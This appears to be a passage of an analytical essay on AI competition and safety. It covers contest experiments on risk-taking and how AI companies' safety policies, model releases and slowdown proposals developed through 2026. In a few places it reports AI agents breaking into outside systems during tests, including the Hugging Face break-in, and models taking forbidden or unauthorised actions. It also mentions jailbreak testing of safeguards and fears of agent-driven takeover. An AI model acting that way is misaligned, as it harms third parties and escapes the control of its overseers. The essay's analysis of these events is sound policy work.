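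The researchers added the 10% version later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That rate is not clear evidence of even a small effect of risk, because the versions ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the versions are not statistically significant.

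Theory predicts a much stronger response to risk than real players showed. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the simulation's main settings, this population chooses Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time under the three caps. In the version that best fits the human data, copying is 200 times less sensitive to earnings. Real players chose Safe more often than predicted when the risk was low, and Unsafe more often than predicted when it was high. Some may have chosen Safe at the 10% cap, where it usually lost them money, because the other button was labelled "unsafe".

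This result is a mild reason to doubt proposals that rely on liability. In the two-firm race model, a large enough penalty makes both firms careful, but the players in this experiment did not change their behavior when the maximum risk of losing everything rose by half. A company with lawyers and insurers would presumably notice such a change, though.

### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. Findings of this kind are weaker than successful predictions, because anyone who tries enough patterns will find some by chance. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how much each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe move when the other circumstances stay the same. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

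The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In the fullest model, an Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.607, which multiplies the odds that the player chooses Unsafe by e^0.607, or about 1.8. A player who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after a Safe move by the rival would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move. These numbers apply to a player who has just chosen Safe and is in an average position in the race. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe, the estimated multiple is about 2.7, but the difference between the two multiples is uncertain.

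The rival's move may not have caused all of this, because it was partly a response to the player's own earlier moves, and two players can settle into a shared habit. In the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). An opponent who chose moves at random would give a cleaner test.

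The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. In the fullest model, each step of lead cuts the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, with a *p*-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The *p*-value rises to 0.113 if the model omits the player's first-round choice. The estimate also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe, the model's coefficients imply that being further ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Simpler models, which assume that position matters equally in all these cases, also give an estimate with the opposite sign.

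Even if the effect is real, some players who fell behind may have chosen Unsafe moves for the money rather than out of fear of losing. A player with no hope of catching up still got 1.4 extra units for each Unsafe move and ran no risk, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback.

### What the design leaves out

Every player competed with a rival for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increases Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among its limits. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group, such as people who faced the same choices alone and won the prize for reaching a fixed number of steps.

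In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) had people watch a number that started at 15 and was more likely to fall than to rise, and decide when to stop it. In the contest, the player who stopped at the higher number won €1.50. In theory, contestants should often let the number run, while someone playing alone should stop it at once. But people took similar risks in both situations, so a researcher who had seen only the contest would have attributed to rivalry risks that people also took alone.

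The AI race experiment also protects the loser from disaster, whereas in most of the race models a disaster hurts every firm. With the 90% cap, the best response to a rival who always chooses Unsafe is to finish half a step behind. Over nine rounds this earns 16.6 units, compared with about 7 for matching the rival throughout. An AI company that came second would have no such protection from a catastrophe. The players also could not harm anyone outside the game, so the results do not show whether people would take the same risks at the public's expense.

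The players were anonymous, could earn a bonus of at most £5, and had no boards, regulators or reputations to think about. People with professional experience may also compete differently. Embrey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kirchler and others in which students took more risk only when their pay depended on their rank, while finance professionals did so even when rank didn't affect their pay.

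Players also had no way to make an agreement. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments. This is a serious gap if the AI race is a stag hunt.

### Experiments that vary the competition

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, changed the competition. They gave 192 students in Norway 100 units in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of those units on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of winning. The player with the most units in each group after the draw won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing. In a group of four, a player who bets less than the other three wins whenever all three lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time.

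| Contestants | Told the winner's total after each round | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 18 | 63% |
| 4 | No | 37 | 28% |
| 4 | Yes | 50 | 20% |

The average bet doubled when groups grew from two to four players, which Eriksen and Kvaløy attribute to stronger competition. But the mistake of betting also reduced a player's chance of winning by less in the larger group. If everyone else bets nothing, betting cuts that chance from 50% to 20% in a pair, but only from 25% to 20% in a group of four.

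The evidence for an effect of news about the winner is more convincing, because both groups of four played by the same rules. Players who heard the winner's total bet more, and the higher that total was, the more they bet in the next round. Armstrong and colleagues' model also has a curse of information, but its teams take more risk because doing so improves their chances, whereas these students were making a mistake. Experience helped only some of them. Among those who heard the winner's total, the share betting zero rose from 7% in the first round to 34% in the last, while those who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 units in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

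Feedback also mattered in an earlier experiment with 280 students. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) paid some students for their own results and had others compete in threes for a single prize. When players bet and saw the results every round, contestants bet an average of 60 units out of 100 and the others bet 49. When players had to fix their bets for three rounds at a time and saw the results only afterwards, contestants bet slightly less than the others, 55 units against 59. Competition therefore increased risk-taking only when players could follow the score closely. In the published version (2014), Eriksen and Kvaløy describe the link between frequent feedback and risk in contests only as a tendency. AI developers can also follow the score closely, because they usually publish test scores when they release a model.

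Pham and colleagues varied the number of players in an AI race game played by AI models instead of people. In races between three, four and five copies of GPT-5-nano, the share of Unsafe moves was 16%, 27% and 22%, respectively. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither share rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races cannot isolate the effect of competition.

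In the first five rounds of the two-player races, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Pham and colleagues also varied the instructions for some models. Describing the company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very averse to it raised these models' share of Unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points. If companies let AI planners make such decisions, the owners' instructions could matter as much as the incentives. But the models may not have fully understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time.

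### When followers gamble and when they give up

Other contests give better evidence that people who fall behind take more risk. In Eriksen and Kvaløy's contest with results after every round, players who were behind bet 68 units on average and leaders bet 47. In *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010), paired players chose between a safe and a risky strategy after one of them had received a head start. The player who was behind tended to take more risk, as theory predicted. The choice also depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles would succeed or fail together. When gambles are linked in this way, a leader can protect the lead by copying the other player. Two AI companies that skip the same test on similar models may be in this position.

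In experiments on patent races, where players spend money to move towards an invention, followers have shown less determination. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a theory which predicts that leaders invest more than followers, and found that they did so only when the follower was far behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) varied the players' starting positions and found that tied players made the most effort, followed by leaders and then followers.

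The contrast is probably due to the cost of catching up. A follower in a patent race pays for extra effort even if it still loses, so giving up saves money, whereas a follower in a winner-takes-all lottery has little to lose by gambling. An AI company that has fallen behind can try to catch up by buying more computing power or by skipping safety tests. If it behaves like the players in these experiments, it will skip tests more readily than it will buy computing power.

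## How AI companies' safety commitments fared under competition

The leading AI companies have published what they will do if their models become dangerous, so anyone can compare those promises with what the companies did once rivals were close behind and a lot of money was at stake.

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic. The frameworks were voluntary,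 so a company that broke its own commitments mostly risked its reputation.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

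OpenAI attached four conditions to the exception. It would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Critics still attacked the exception, as Fortune (2025) reported the next day.

Such an exception helps a company compete, since safeguards can delay a launch or block requests that a rival's product would accept, and customers may leave. It can also reasonably be defended on safety grounds, because if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, blocking the same help elsewhere protects few people.

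But every company can use this argument, and small additions to the risk accumulate, as Carlsmith warned about individual releases. In Polborn's model of a race, every player ends up as reckless as the most reckless one. OpenAI's fourth condition allows almost as much recklessness.

It is unclear whether the exception has reduced safety. Writing an exception down does not lower a safeguard, and a company without one might make the same adjustment and tell nobody. Laws also limit what the exception can do. OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, and its legal duties still apply when a rival is careless.

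### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had a similar exception before OpenAI did. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, could be triggered by an ordinary competitor, because it applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

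On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several demanding protections, including security strong enough to stop thieves working for a government, are now only recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, and gave up the promise because it expected safety and competition to conflict.

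The company also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had done little, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research institute, considers the highest level of security it defines "currently not possible".

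Apart from competition, the best explanation for a company dropping a promise to pause until it has adequate security is that such security is impossible. Keeping the promise would mean stopping indefinitely, and a company might well drop it even if it had no rivals. But a company without rivals could also wait while others worked on the problem, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is more critical and describes Anthropic's safety as a "veneer" that it used for marketing. However, Anthropic built new systems to block help with biological weapons in order to comply with the old policy, and it has kept them. Anthropic says their cost was reasonable, so keeping them is only weak evidence of sincerity.

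The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is about to build a model that could dramatically speed up research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

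These commitments closely match the theory of races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows the ranking takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Matching careful rivals is the cooperative choice in a stag hunt. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in many of the models.

Anthropic's decision to give up a promise about future models is the clearest case of safety yielding to competition, because the company itself named competition as a reason. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Its revenue was about to more than double in a single quarter, and a long pause in training would have given customers time to move to newer models from other companies. However, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic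 did not lower any existing protection, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

### A model held back for nine weeks

Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to these abilities and states in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. Hacking had never been a formal category in the policy, and version 3.0 had dropped even the references to it. A reader relying on the written commitments that spring would have wrongly expected Anthropic to release the model.

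Anthropic offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $125 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). The programmer Simon Willison thought restricting access sounded necessary. He reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser.

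On June 9, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public at $50 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had gone from judging existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. The release did not break a promise, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had strong enough safeguards. But it is open to doubt whether the safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

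The main safeguard is separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, this applied to requests about hacking and to most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

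These precautions cost money. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of the revenue it could have earned by offering its best model to the general public. After the launch, it switched to the older model in up to 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, a policy that thezvi links to the company's slower growth.

However, the cost was probably modest. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the quarter that included the restriction, and $100 million was less than 1% of that revenue. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the firm Artificial Analysis also ranked Anthropic's Fable 5 first and its Opus 4.8 second, so customers who wanted the best available model would have chosen Anthropic anyway.

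A shortage of computing power could also explain part of the delay. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and said a longer period would depend on capacity. A company that cannot serve everyone loses less by restricting access. Refusing to sell a model because it is too powerful is also good advertising. But neither explanation accounts for the safeguards on Fable 5, which annoyed paying customers and targeted the abilities Anthropic had given in April as its reason for the delay.

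With the restriction, Anthropic therefore gave up some of Fable 5's usefulness for safety, but it did not delay the release for long. It wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. One would expect a company in a race to choose limiting its product over delaying it further.

### After the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. The companies announced this about a week apart (PBS, 2026). In the best-known case, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

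The companies had anticipated some of the danger. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, so they did not yet trigger required protections. Anthropic had reported in April that its models took clearly forbidden actions on rare occasions, and that its methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems.

OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic, at least on paper. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Both companies also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging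 Face incident when he called for slower progress that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Meanwhile, both companies kept selling agents. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Fable 5 had been off the market for part of the summer, but only after a US government order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

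This case is unclear. A pause in training delays future products but doesn't affect current sales, so the harm to the company depends on how long the pause lasts. Two weeks would do OpenAI very little harm, especially if it could use the same computers for something else, while six months could lose it the lead. A company whose agents have just escaped from a test also has selfish reasons to stop and find out why, since they might damage its own systems next. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the talk of caution might appeal to investors and strengthen the companies' political influence.

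The incidents are also weak evidence that competition was a cause. They happened because companies had not isolated their tests properly. Haste may have contributed, but careless people make the same mistake without competitive pressure.

### The threshold arrives

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause had practical consequences soon afterward. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic defines it as the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 the company concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not reached it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall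 rate of progress rather than on what current models had done.

Version 3.0 of the policy sets out in separate columns what Anthropic would do at this point and what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic introduced this division in February, and its policy page lists three more versions published by the end of May.

| Danger | What Anthropic undertook to do | What it recommends for the industry |
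|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the model | Run ambitious research projects on security | Show that even governments' hackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model |
| Insiders misuse the model | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs | Show that no employee, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe |
| The model has dangerous goals | Assess its behaviour systematically, including by examining its internal workings | Show that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |

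Anthropic thus promised to work on these problems and recommended that developers show they had solved them. Its own commitments required money and staff time, but allowed it to keep training and selling stronger models in the meantime.

Anthropic also committed to having at least one independent expert review its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, which asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too.

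The old policy had two thresholds for AI research, and the higher one used the same two-years-in-one test. Even at the lower one, Anthropic had committed to making a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund explain that it no longer commits to this. Nobody can know whether the old policy would have stopped Anthropic in November, because the company might have met its requirements or used the exception for careless rivals. But if it had not met them, it would have had to choose in public between pausing and using the exception, which the new policy did not require.

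There is also a good argument for the change. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2012 proposal for tool AI began the debate about planners, led the work on version 3.0. One justification was that a company has a reason to deny reaching a threshold if reaching it would have severe consequences for the company. Anthropic's announcement fits this argument well. Once meeting the threshold no longer threatened a pause, the company announced this based on expectations alone, though it could have waited for firmer evidence.

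The share sale may also explain the announcement, which both warned of a danger and advertised a strength. A company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose serious risks, and rapid progress attracts investors. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give Anthropic a competitive advantage.

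### The dispute over Anthropic's strategy

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that recursive self-improvement could escape human control while racing to achieve it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that favour it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories. They include people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up.

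The documents support the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges. The claim that it did so "quietly" is less fair, since the company published the new policy with a long explanation of what had failed. Some signatories have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company. These interests do not make the criticism wrong, and many other signatories, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, have no obvious commercial stake.

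Anthropic's defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway and that the world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is critical of this reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. The company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

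This is Tan's saviour premium. A company may be right that its system is safer than its rivals', but if several companies believe this, they all hurry and most of them are wrong. The defence is stronger if a careful leader also makes its rivals more careful. Anthropic has some evidence for this, because other companies copied its first policy and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the idea. Williams and Freund worry that rivals may now copy the weaker version too.

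Anthropic has also accepted disadvantages that a company using safety only for marketing would probably avoid. It has fought the White House in court over restrictions on how the US Department of Defense may use its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its position on safety could bring disproportionate regulation.

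Delaying a model over safety concerns will cost Anthropic's shareholders more now that the company is public. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and each of its seven founders holds more than $20 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If a delayed model reduced the share price by only 1%, each founder would lose more than $200 million. The trust that appoints four of the seven directors is supposed to protect the company's mission against such pressure, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it.

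### The restraint that nobody hears about

Of these five episodes, only the restriction of Mythos Preview clearly shows a company giving up sales for safety. The episodes do not show how often companies do this, because broken promises are more likely to make the news than withheld products. Anyone can compare a new policy with the old one, but outsiders usually cannot tell when a company has quietly withheld a product.

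Uneven publicity can greatly distort the record of how companies resolve conflicts between safety and profit. Suppose companies face 20 such conflicts and choose safety in ten. If the public hears about eight of the cases in which they chose profit and two of those in which they chose safety, companies will seem to choose profit 80% of the time, although the true figure is 50%.

Anthropic's early history offers a possible example of hidden restraint. According to Futurism, Amodei has said that in the summer of 2022 he decided against releasing a powerful model because he was worried about the risks. Months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the headlines. If his account is accurate, Anthropic held back a working product that turned out to have an enormous market, and a rival soon filled the gap. The public knows about the decision because Amodei described it afterwards, when doing so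 helped Anthropic's reputation, and Futurism treats the story as part of a carefully made image.

Not all unreported cases would favour the companies. Companies can also skip a test or loosen a safeguard without telling anyone, and they have a strong incentive to publicise restraint that makes them look responsible or their technology look powerful. Nobody knows which kind of unreported case is more common.

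A full list of the models that companies finish, with completion and release dates, would help a great deal. Anthropic's new policy provides a small part of this information by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover unreleased models that staff use for large-scale research without human supervision. They could therefore show how long the company keeps a powerful model to itself, but they would not cover a model it abandoned partway through training because the early results were alarming.

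## Attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading AI companies publicly called for slower progress and delayed some of their own work, but kept releasing stronger models. This is the most direct test so far of whether safety concerns can slow the development of AI planning systems, because the products worked, customers wanted them, rivals were close behind, and the companies gave safety as their reason for slowing down.

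### A letter and an essay

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei signed it. The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

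The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, because they thought no company could do it alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the letter and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter is good evidence that people in the industry feel trapped, but they could feel that way in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

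On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the growth of capabilities. He was persuaded by AI speeding up its own development since about the start of summer, and by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

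Amodei also said he had not supported a pause when others proposed one in 2023 because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought another year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

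His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
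3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators do not slow anything by themselves, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it had kept a promise to slow down. The third step is awkward because Amodei wanted to negotiate with China while also keeping advanced chips from it, so that the American lead would widen over the next three to five years. The Indian Express reports his view that a wider lead would leave both sides more room to agree on limits later. He suggested beginning with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, because a full global pause would be extremely hard to verify.

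### Agreement among rivals, refusal from two governments

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also gave public support, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Trump denuncia suposta 'conspiração doentia' contra a inteligência artificial*. These endorsements did not require the companies to do anything, and any chief executive would benefit if competitors slowed down. Altman was more specific two days later, saying that OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, an argument that the risks are under control, before any large training run likely to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

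President Trump rejected the idea on September 14. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart (High IQ!) President" and that whoever won the AI race with China would control the world economy, as The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026) reports. He described the opposition to AI and data centres as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Senator Bernie Sanders found the proposal too weak. He called it a start, but said that people racing towards a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

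China's government objected too. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry also criticised the essay. These objections were mostly to the chip restrictions, and Chinese leaders have their own worries about AI. Each government thus treated the essay as helping the other, which makes the third step look remote. But Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, and Amodei has since praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

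### What the companies did next

In the eleven weeks after the September essay, the three leading developers released at least eight new models, counting Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Released |
| September 28 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Rollout halted |
| Mid-October to November 18 | Google | Four Gemini 4 models, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon | Released |
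| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Released |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Released |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article hostile to the company. The dates for Google's models come from Freedom Bunker's polemic *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that raised the question of whether the calls for pacing were empty. The autumn releases do not settle this, because a company usually finishes most of a model's training well before selling it. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, so Anthropic must have built nearly all of it before the essay appeared. A slowdown that began in September would mostly show up as models that arrive late in 2027. The autumn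 releases do show that no company thought the danger serious enough to keep a finished model off the market for long.

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an exception, because OpenAI had a product and customers but still held back for safety. It halted the model's rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt was short. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale within about two months, and Anthropic and Google both released new models in the meantime.

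That autumn, besides pausing training in September, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company also postponed its sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet on September 29, the day after it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech at that event, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins, according to Basu.

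Google does not appear to have announced any delay, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's essay. It released its four Gemini 4 models within about five weeks and advertised Neon as first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker reported that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". An outsider could not tell from the release dates whether Google was taking the opportunity to catch up while two other leading developers held something back, or was following its existing schedule.

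### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The last would let regulators block a model that reached a certain capability level without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

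Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

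The delay gives Anthropic time for safety and security work. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Reassigning people is harder to fake than changing a release date, because those people stop working on making the next model more capable. But some of this work also protects Anthropic's property. A competitor that stole the model would avoid paying to train it, so Anthropic would want strong security even if its models were harmless.

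A second measure concerns recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend the wait. This would give people time to study a new model before it is used to develop the next one.

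Accounts of a third measure differ slightly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* confirms that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a hold on some newer models until Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse improve. Customers can still buy everything that was already on sale, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. By early December, there had hardly been time for the pause to cost Anthropic anything.

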